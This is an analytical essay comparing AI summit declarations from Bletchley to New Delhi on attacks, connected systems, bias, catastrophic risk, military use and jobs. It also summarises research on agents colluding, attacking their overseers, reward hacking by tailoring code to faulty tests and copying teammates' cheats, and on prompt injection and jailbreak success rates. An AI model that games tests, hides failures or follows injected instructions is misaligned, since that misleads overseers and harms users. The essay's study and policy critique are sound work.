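*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides failures among groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have compatible goals but fail to fit their actions together, like two drivers who meet in a narrow lane and both swerve to the same side. They conflict when their goals clash, as when two companies' purchasing agents keep outbidding each other for the same scarce part. They collude when they cooperate in a way that harms someone else. For example, two pricing agents might both keep prices high even though neither company told its agent to fix prices, and testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong.

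Hammond and colleagues also identify seven factors that make such failures more likely. One is network effects, and one of their case studies concerns falsehoods and bias that spread as AI systems pass information along. Another case study describes AI agents that attacked the agents overseeing them without being prompted.

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures how it spreads. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed beforehand, on 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated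 if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions, which were labelled "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

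In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents who received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who received an empty record without it. An apparently harmless line in the instructions, which are part of the system around the model, had increased cheating about sevenfold.

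Catching the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat, possibly because a rejected cheat still contains a working method for passing the test. A warning from an honest agent was more effective if it came early. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did when it was labelled "accepted".

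Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Where they posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. No agent cheated on a second problem, so the habit did not last in the networks. It was more persistent within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

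The experiments show that a model can behave very differently when it works alongside other agents, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with an impossible test. The first 14 experiments used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Results for other models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, in another 2026 study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the Opus 5.5 result doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general are immune.

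### The dispute over where safety lies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that testing a model can never settle whether it is safe. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published by AI as Normal Technology and publicised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) that March, gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the recipient to a malicious web page. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. A model that writes it has no access to the web page, so it cannot distinguish the criminal's request from an office manager's, and would have to refuse to write emails at all to be sure of refusing the criminal.

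Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ones any biologist asks. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They still consider red-teaming useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, but not as a way to certify a model as safe.

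They allow some exceptions, such as a model that reproduces copyrighted text it has memorised, because the output is a problem whatever the user does with it. They also limit the argument mainly to misuse, and think it applies "less strongly" to prompt injection. The email assistant's model could in principle prevent the theft by ignoring the stranger's line, because that line is in the text it reads. The phishing case is different because the decisive information never reaches the model, and training cannot supply it.

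Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that the right place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Companies already check individual models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards adapted to each model's capabilities. Before anyone connects a model to other systems, it is useful to know whether it can plan a cyberattack.

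The record on prompt injection since 2024 also supports Cullen, because developers have trained considerable resistance into the models themselves. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on the benchmark Zou and colleagues built from their contest, single attacks succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against that model.

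Indirect attacks remain harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time when an attacker's instructions arrived in outside material, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks. At that rate, an agent that reads hundreds of web pages a day gives attackers many chances to succeed. More training does not reliably fix this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of their targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. ITPro's *OpenAI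 says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* quotes OpenAI describing prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

Cullen's position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than their titles suggest. Cullen is right that a dangerous capability found in a model is a warning to everyone who builds on it. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a test that finds no danger is weak evidence that a system with other tools, other instructions or a second model is safe. Experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Vaid show this.

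Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people still treat safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were one. A company could establish that its model was safe before release, and everyone would know whom to blame if it was not. Blame for the Cline break-in was harder to assign, because Anthropic had made the model, GitHub ran the machines it worked on, Cline had given it the power to run commands, and a stranger appears to have written the sentence that triggered the break-in.

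## What each declaration says about attacks and systems

Governments did not agree in any of the declarations that somebody should test a connected system as a whole. Only one text comes close, and it covers the subject in eleven words.

### Bletchley and the meaning of "cybersecurity"

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, attributes the substantial risks of frontier AI to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Its signatories are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and they add that frontier AI may amplify disinformation. The declaration does not use the words "attack", "adversarial" or "plugin", and the only tools it mentions are for safety testing.

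The wording supports reading "cybersecurity" as a field in which AI may do harm, not as the security of the AI itself. "Such risks" refers back to misuse and loss of control, and the signatories paired cybersecurity with biotechnology, where the worry is that someone will use AI to make a pathogen. Apart from "cybersecurity", the word "security" appears only once, in "food security".

Rescorla treats hacking with AI and attacks on AI as separate problems that need different remedies. If AI is very good at finding flaws in software, defenders have to find and fix them faster. But an AI agent can't be trusted once it has read material from a third party, even if it is bad at hacking. According to Rescorla, current best practice is to assume that the agent will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

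The signatories also said that catastrophe could come from "the most significant capabilities of these AI models". Thacker was worried about systems that are dangerous even though their models lack such capabilities. A policy that starts from the most capable models will cover those systems only by chance.

The declaration's defenders have a better argument in the word "misuse". The signatories encouraged developers to be open about their plans "to prevent misuse", and jailbreaking a chatbot to get instructions for a nerve agent is certainly misuse. If anyone can get past a model's refusals, its developer has not prevented much misuse, so a generous reader could find an implied promise to resist jailbreaks. Mishcon de Reya's *The AI Safety Summit is over*, a law firm's summary of the summit discussions, records the view that current safeguards were unlikely to be adequate, given how fast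 the technology was advancing.

The declaration does not include that view, however. It refers to "misuse", which is a poor substitute because it does not tell readers that jailbreaks exist. Misuse is something a person does with a model, and a jailbreak is one way to make it possible. People can also misuse a model without a jailbreak, for example by giving it only the harmless parts of a harmful task. A developer could train its model to refuse dangerous requests, publish the average refusal rate and claim to have acted against misuse, without ever letting a skilled attacker try to get past the refusals.

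Prompt injection fits the wording even less well. The attacker who hides an instruction in an email is not the assistant's user, and the user has done nothing wrong. Although the assistant no longer does what its user wants, the resulting theft is not one of the "unintended" problems of control that the signatories wrote about, because the attacker intends it.

The signatories discussed AI already in everyday use, mentioning housing, employment, transport and health, among other fields. They listed about a dozen matters that needed attention there, including fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight. Resistance to attack is not on the list, although researchers had known about such attacks for many years, as the University of Edinburgh points out.

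### One sentence in Seoul

The leaders who met in Seoul six months later did not fill the gap. Their declaration called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI without naming anything AI should be secure against. In the attached statement of intent, they considered sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents, both of which could help against attacks. The word "robustness" appears there, but it refers to the scientific quality of the signatories' own work.

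The ministers filled this gap the next day, at least on paper. Paragraph 1.2 of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists criteria for assessing the risks of frontier AI. These include "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation" under safeguards, and "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated" under deployment contexts. Thacker had found both subjects missing at Bletchley.

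The list also gives some evidence of what "misuse" meant to the ministers, most of whom represented countries that had also signed at Bletchley. They listed "foreseeable uses and misuses" separately, after adversarial attacks. They would have had less reason to mention both if they had thought that misuse already included attacks on safeguards.

But the ministers wrote only that the criteria "may include" these things, so an assessor could leave out both and still follow the text. The ministers also did not say who should carry out the assessments, when, or how strong an attack a safeguard should withstand.

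They also covered attacks and systems separately. An assessor could satisfy both criteria by attacking the model alone and writing a description of the software around it, without attacking the finished system. That would miss the email assistant case, where the harm depends on the combination of an attack and a set of permissions.

The criteria were meant to help governments identify thresholds, which the ministers had not yet set. The ministers wanted to find the point at which risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations", which made resistance to attack a secondary matter. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could cross such a threshold whether an expert needs ten minutes or ten days to break its safeguards. The difference matters only when somebody decides whether the safeguards are "appropriate", and the ministers gave no standard for that.

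The thresholds were also meant for severe risks. The ministers' two examples were help with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. The flaw in Microsoft's Copilot and the break-in at Cline were far less serious than either, so governments could have adopted strict thresholds of this kind without addressing the flaw or the break-in.

In paragraph 1.1 of the Australian government's copy, the ministers considered it imperative to guard against risks from "current and frontier AI models or systems". This wording bears on Thacker's complaint about current models, but the ministers named no attacks until the next paragraph, where they were discussing only frontier AI. The criteria could therefore apply to the most popular chatbots, which ran on frontier models, but not to an older or smaller model in a customer-service chatbot.

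In paragraph 1.4, the ministers mentioned "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception". They were describing AI that gets round its own safeguards to escape human oversight, not jailbreaks by an attacker. They also discussed AI with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", and wanted more data on its risks and on safeguards such as meaningful human oversight. This is the nearest any government text comes to discussing agents. Human oversight would help against prompt injection only if the person could see what the agent had done, and attackers in the second public contest had to hide this.

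Even the signatories seem to have given little prominence to the sentence on attacks and systems. The UK government's press release on the ministers' agreement covers weapons, human oversight, thresholds and cooperation on testing, but not attacks on AI or the broader system.

### What the companies promised

The companies made their own commitments the day before the ministers signed. These commitments do not use the words "adversarial" or "attack", but they include more that would be of practical use against attacks than any government promised.

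In AGORA's copy of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming" of their frontier models and systems "for severe and novel threats". An old attack that gets an assistant to reveal the contents of someone's mailbox is arguably neither severe nor novel, so a company could keep this promise without testing for it. The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, and did not limit that promise to severe or novel threats. Microsoft, one of the signatories, learned of the flaw in Copilot from an outside report, although this does not show that the commitment prompted the report.

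The companies also agreed that their risk assessments "should consider" how effective their safeguards are against foreseeable misuse. This is stronger than the ministers' "may include". It also implies testing against attackers, because nobody can find out how effective a safeguard is without trying to get past it. But the companies did not specify how hard testers should try. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their developers' own tests.

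On systems, the companies promised to consider the context in which their models "are developed and deployed". A developer can do this thoroughly for its own products, but it is much harder when another company builds the system. Anthropic signed the commitments, but Cline, which gave Anthropic's model the ability to run commands, did not. Anthropic could have considered coding assistants in general without knowing that Cline's two processes shared temporary storage.

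The companies used "cybersecurity" to mean protecting the AI itself, a sense that was missing at Bletchley. They promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for model weights that they owned and had not released. This covers hackers who break into a server and employees who steal the weights. It does not obviously cover model extraction, which needs no break-in. It also does not protect against jailbreaks or prompt injection, because neither requires access to the weights. The promise stops applying to an open-weight model once its weights are released.

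The companies specified at the end of their text that all these promises apply only to frontier AI. Their definition is narrower than the one at Bletchley, which included "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities. The companies' definition covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes a classifier that reads road signs for a car. It also excludes the weaker model when an attacker combines two. Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, the weak models in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, were already well behind the most capable models when Meta and Mistral AI signed.

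### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris declaration drops both subjects. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada repeatedly calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", usually at the end of a longer list of adjectives, but does not name any attack. It explains AI systems once, as "hardware, infrastructure, models", in a passage about energy use.

The Paris statement's short paragraph on trust and safety contains one specific risk, the effect of AI on "information integrity". In the same paragraph, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". This acknowledges the companies' red-teaming promises without adopting them, although a defender of the text could argue that it carries them forward. The signatories did not mention the ministers' criteria.

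The governments whose leaders endorsed the statement had access to expert evidence on the subject. An international panel published the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, shortly before the summit, and the University of Edinburgh counted 32 uses of "adversarial" or "adversary" in it. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its foreign counterparts, is dated three days before the summit opened. It called for secure AI supply chains and asked for the discussion to continue after the summit. Parts of these governments were therefore familiar with the subject, even though the statement omits it.

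The New Delhi Declaration is better in one respect, because it plainly refers to the security of the AI itself, which the Bletchley signatories had not mentioned. In a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", its endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", according to the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, and call for "robust" AI. Someone looking for a reference to attacks could reasonably say that security must mean security against something.

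The declaration does not specify which threats "security in AI systems" covers. They could include stolen weights, poisoned training data, prompt injection or unauthorized physical access to servers. The declaration mentions "potential security aspects" that need better understanding, but the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the final text. "Systems" seems to be a general word for AI, since the declaration does not discuss tools, permissions or agents. It supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and "technical solutions" but does not describe any.

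The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes a shift in the summits' discussion of safety, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. The endorsers replaced a short list of specific dangers with a description of good AI, and neither the list nor the description covers attacks. The shift therefore did not address Thacker's concerns, which were about ordinary security rather than the survival of humanity.

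The section does offer a practical shared library of resources, the Trusted AI Commons. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, lists red-teaming frameworks, benchmarks and auditing tools among its intended contents. These could help a government with little expertise to test a chatbot before buying it. However, the Commons creates no duty to test anything, and it was unfinished when the endorsers recognised its "development". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, invited developers to submit tools for it until 31 March 2026, more than a month after the summit.

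A country could also endorse the declaration without joining the Commons. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the Indian government's list of summit documents, lists the framework for the Commons separately. In February 2026, CPPR counted 22 countries supporting the framework, about a quarter of the countries that endorsed the declaration. They included the United Kingdom, France and Japan, but not the United States.

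The companies' New Delhi commitments don't deal with attacks. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, the companies promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI by the next summit, and to improve how they evaluate AI in different languages and cultures. The evaluations might reveal some security problems by accident, since chatbots can be less safe in languages that are rare in their training data. But the Indian ministry's description, reported by Global Government Forum, is about how well AI works for speakers of those languages, not whether attackers can exploit the languages.

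Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed in both Seoul and New Delhi. The later commitments don't cancel the earlier ones, so these companies' promises on red-teaming and safeguards still stand. But the New Delhi commitments add nothing to those promises, even though AI systems changed a great deal between the two signings. In May 2024 most people used AI as a chatbot, but by February 2026 companies were giving agents access to mailboxes, browsers and code.

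Participants in New Delhi did talk about agents. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* describes an event on monitoring them, which the nonprofit held as part of the official programme with speakers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that many other risks he had heard people discuss "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" also "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

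### The texts side by side

In the table, a subject counts as named only if a reader could recognise it from the wording.

| Text | Attacks on AI | Connected systems | Measure attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Not named, though "misuse" covers some of the harm | Not named | Safety testing in general |
| Seoul Declaration and statement of intent, 2024 | Not named | Not named | Scientific cooperation in general |
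| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Named | Named | Optional criteria for assessing frontier AI |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 (companies) | Not named, but implied by red-teaming | Deployment context only | Red-teaming, reporting of vulnerabilities, protection of unreleased weights |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Not named | Not named | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | "Security in AI systems", but no attack named | Not named | A voluntary library of tools |
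| New Delhi commitments, 2026 (companies) | Not named | Not named | None on either subject |

### What survives of the 2023 objection

Thacker was right that the Bletchley Declaration omits connected systems. He was also almost entirely right that it omits attacks on models, though its term "misuse" includes some of what people do with jailbreaks. His objection no longer applies to the summits as a whole, because the ministers in Seoul named both subjects.

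Still, no government promised in any of these texts to do anything specific about attacks on AI or about connected systems. Suppose a company is about to give its staff the email assistant that a stranger can use to steal the salary file. The Seoul ministers' criteria would allow an assessor to consider this danger but would not require it, and the theft of one company's salary file is too small to count as a severe risk. The companies' commitments might lead the model's developer to reward someone for reporting the flaw, but they would not bind the company that set up the assistant, because it never signed them.

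The ministers' wording also has limited support. The Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and 62 of them, including China, Brazil and Russia, had not signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. No summit text commits those 62 countries even to the view that robustness against attacks is worth considering.

Brevity doesn't justify omitting the two subjects. The ministers named both in only eighteen words, and the declaration endorsed in New Delhi had space for a playbook on workforce development and a network of scientific institutions.

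## Other risks that critics find missing

Critics have called two of the summits a "missed opportunity", for nearly opposite reasons. In October 2023, more than 100 organisations and experts, including trade unions and human rights groups, used the phrase about Bletchley (Open Rights Group, *Letter to Rishi Sunak*). They complained that the organisers had sidelined the workers and communities whom AI affects most, and that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote dangers (letter quoted by UNI Global Union). After the Paris summit, Anthropic used the same phrase because it thought governments were paying too little attention to several of those dangers. Adding Thacker's two subjects, attacks and connected systems, would not have satisfied either side.

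The table shows which other risks a reader could recognise from the wording of the four main government texts.

| Risk | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and privacy | Both named | Privacy only | Neither | Neither |
| Human rights | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
| Catastrophic misuse | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
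| Loss of human control | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Military use | Not named | Not named | Excluded by a note | Not named |
| Harm to jobs | Employment, as a field of use | Reskilling only | Effects on jobs, as a subject for study | Reskilling only |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | "Market concentration" | Not named |

### Harms that are already happening

On the day the UK government published the Bletchley Declaration, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, gave a speech in London about people whom AI had already harmed. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) argued that governments should define AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. She described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a young father wrongly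 imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether these harms were not "existential" for them.

Others criticised the declaration directly. In City A.M.'s *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*, Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, regretted its emphasis on frontier models. She pointed out that powerful AI systems introduced over the previous decade were already causing documented harm. Lewis Liu, who ran the AI company Eigen Technologies, feared that the big companies' agenda would lead governments to neglect bias and intellectual property.

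Liu was right that the signatories did not mention intellectual property. But they did list bias, human rights, fairness and privacy, and called all these issues "critically important". The declaration therefore mentions most present harms but contains no measures to address them. The signatories' agenda for action deals only with frontier AI, and on everyday harms they merely welcomed the efforts of other international bodies. Near the beginning of the declaration, they acknowledged the kind of problem faced by the man who lost his health cover, but they gave no government the task of addressing it.

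The British hosts could reply that this was a sensible division of labour. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that they called the summit to identify next steps on frontier AI. Harris herself noted that existing US laws on privacy and consumer protection already applied to AI companies. This is a good reply as long as someone else addresses the risks the summit left out. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had promised that the new UK AI Safety Institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. But *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

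The ministers in Seoul kept the references to privacy but dropped those to bias and fairness. They mentioned human rights mainly as something AI could help to protect. But they encouraged developers and users of AI to "remedy" adverse impacts, and none of the other three texts mentions remedies. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based", but only called for a "global reflection" on rights and several other subjects.

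The New Delhi declaration contains no reference to human rights, bias, privacy or surveillance. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) describes the declaration as cautious about risks ranging "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, but none of these appears in the text.

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) contrasts the summit's rhetoric with what Amnesty found in India. In the state of Telangana, an automated system excluded thousands of people from food, income and housing support. In Hyderabad, Amnesty investigated the effects of facial recognition on human rights. Amnesty wants binding rules that prohibit technologies incompatible with human rights. Adding the word "rights" to the summit's declaration would not meet that demand, and the Bletchley Declaration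 does not meet it either.

A month before the summit, researchers including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a US group critical of the technology industry, objected that the summits' formal commitments addressed "a narrow band of future-looking risks" (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). They found much less in them on labour, competition and children's safety online. They were right about children, whom none of the four texts mentions.

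The New Delhi Declaration removed the future-looking risks without addressing present harms instead. Campaigners on the two subjects had often seemed to compete for governments' attention, but the declaration left out both groups' concerns. Kak dismissed it as "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took its broad support, especially the US endorsement, as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda.

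CPPR, one of India's defenders, credits it with redirecting the discussion towards inclusion, access, economic growth and digital sovereignty, all of which matter to India's development. People who cannot afford AI or use it in their own language are also at a disadvantage now, and the Bletchley signatories offered them little beyond support for capacity building. But wider access would not help the people in Telangana, whose problem was with an automated system the state already used.

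### The disappearance of catastrophic risk

Critics also complain that governments have stopped naming catastrophic dangers, which is easier to confirm. The Bletchley signatories warned that misuse and control problems could cause "even catastrophic" harm. The Seoul ministers named chemical and biological weapons in paragraph 1.3 and AI that evades human oversight in paragraph 1.4.

Nine months later, the Paris signatories named neither danger. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. This is slightly overstated, since the signatories used the word "safety" several times. The New Delhi endorsers dropped the word and any reference to Bletchley or Seoul. TIME noted that the companies' New Delhi commitments also did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts.

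The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Anthropic wanted governments to pay more attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to the risks of AI acting autonomously. It also asked them to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. Anthropic has a stake in the debate, since it sells AI and put democracies' lead in the technology first on its list of concerns. The British government declined to sign for a similar reason, saying the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, although that text addresses those questions no better.

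Kraus found the same change outside the summits. In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, produced a code of conduct advising developers to test models for biological threats and self-replication. The G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, see the New Delhi summit as a continuation of the Paris summit, with a clear move away from safety and governance towards innovation and national champions. Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, calls the New Delhi summit the "logical conclusion" of that shift.

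The best reply is that the work continues elsewhere. Kraus mentions joint testing by several safety institutes, a first AI dialogue between Britain and China, and an agreed set of research priorities from Singapore, although he thinks such efforts are increasingly the exception. The summits' scientific work has also continued with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a foreword, the British minister for AI looked forward to seeing the report showcased in New Delhi. The evidence on catastrophic risks was therefore available at the summit, although the declaration left it out.

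Some people who worry about these risks were less disappointed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential". He thought it mattered most that countries had made any commitments at all, because they could build binding ones on them.

Neither reply shows that the omission is harmless. An expert report informs governments but does not record their agreement. Many of the New Delhi endorsers did not sign at Bletchley or in Seoul, so they have never endorsed a summit text that identifies AI-assisted weapons or loss of control as a danger.

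### Military use

The summits deliberately left out military AI. A note to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no such note, but they do not discuss military uses of AI either. The Seoul ministers' paragraph on weapons concerns non-state actors, not the signatories' own armed forces. The New Delhi text omits the subject without explanation.

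Governments have dealt with military AI in separate declarations. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 30 countries had joined a US commitment to use the technology responsibly. Its principles include rigorous legal review and compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

Another series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The third summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, begins with the benefits of military AI, such as exposing fewer personnel to danger and protecting civilians better. It then recognises that military AI can present risks and that countries need a better shared understanding of them (REAIM, 2026). One of its 20 principles affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

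Support for these documents has fallen. The Singaporean international studies school RSIS (2026) counted more than 50 endorsements for the first, more than 60 for the second and 40 for the third. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña meeting signed there, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsing countries. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on that list, although all five endorsed the New Delhi Declaration about two weeks after the meeting.

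Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments may all be safer if everyone accepts limits, but each fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not.

These figures support keeping military AI out of the main summits. If the hosts had insisted on including it, they might well have lost the United States and China, whose participation gave the civil declarations much of their value. It is also more honest to state an exclusion than to use a vague phrase that might or might not cover the armed forces. But an army can use the same general-purpose model as an office, and a failure in military use may kill people. The case for exclusion also assumes that another forum covers the subject, and the forum in A Coruña does not include the strongest military powers.

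Smaller agreements may be more realistic. Kraus reports that President Biden and President Xi of China agreed to limit the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. The promise is narrow, but their governments are two of those whose restraint matters most.

### Jobs and the concentration of power

None of the four texts mentions that AI may put people out of work. The Bletchley Declaration mentions employment only as a field in which organisations already used AI. That could include biased hiring software, but hardly the loss of a whole occupation. The Seoul ministerial statement and the New Delhi declaration cover teaching workers new skills, which helps only if there are jobs for them afterwards.

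The Paris signatories went further by agreeing to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on the job market. They also mentioned working conditions and dialogue between employers and workers. Anthropic's criticism of Paris is weakest here. The company warned of possibly the largest change to the global labour market in history, but the first step it proposed was for governments to measure the effects, which is roughly what the observatories were for. The companies' promise in New Delhi to publish findings on how people use AI, which Nolan says was meant to inform policymakers about jobs and skills, could also help. Measurement is the one area in which the later summits clearly improved on Bletchley. The signatories did not try to decide who should pay if the measured effects are bad.

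In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, a speech to political leaders and company executives at Bletchley, Kak (2023) argued that power was becoming concentrated in a few companies that were accumulating the data, computing power, talent and capital on which AI depends. She considered this bad for democracy and warned that financial institutions' reliance on the same few suppliers created single points of failure. The declaration, published the day before, does not mention this concentration of power.

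The Paris signatories listed "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities. Their closest practical measure was a platform to support public-interest AI with resources such as data and computing power. The New Delhi endorsers instead wrote about "democratizing AI resources" and making them more affordable. Nolan thinks this sidesteps the problem, since the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

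techUK, a British industry association, reads the text more generously. It argues that the endorsers rejected the concentration of AI in a few states or companies when they wrote that AI's promise depends on humanity sharing its benefits. But sharing benefits is different from sharing control. A country may get cheap access to an American model and still have no say over its price or whether it remains available. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that every institution using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch sells an alternative to American models, but the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 four months later supported his point.

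Deshmukh and colleagues warned in January that the summit's work on democratisation might focus on mere "access" and avoid the distribution of power, and the final text does this.

Perhaps the best defence of the omission is that competition authorities are better placed to act than summits. Kak herself pointed to work by regulators in the United States and Britain, which have legal powers that no declaration can provide. But those powers help a country less if it imports all its AI, and many such countries attended the New Delhi summit.

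### Whether a longer list would help

A declaration that covered every risk critics find missing would be very long and would set no priorities. The Bletchley signatories came close to this when they called about a dozen issues "critically important" without ranking them. Before the New Delhi summit ended, analysts predicted that its broad focus would make strong pledges unlikely. Even Deshmukh and colleagues, who wanted the summits to cover more risks, thought New Delhi's official themes could "appear unfocused".

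Concentrating on a few risks can make a proposal more specific. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set aside labour markets, the environment and global inequality, while acknowledging that they matter. This narrower focus let them propose a treaty based on the computing power used to train a model. Developers of models above a set threshold would have to undergo audits, and a network of safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty might help against a dangerous frontier model, but it would do nothing about a small program that wrongly cancels somebody's health cover.

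The Seoul Ministerial Statement also supports the case for a short list. The ministers singled out two severe risks and planned thresholds for them, and no other government text in the series links a danger to a task so clearly.

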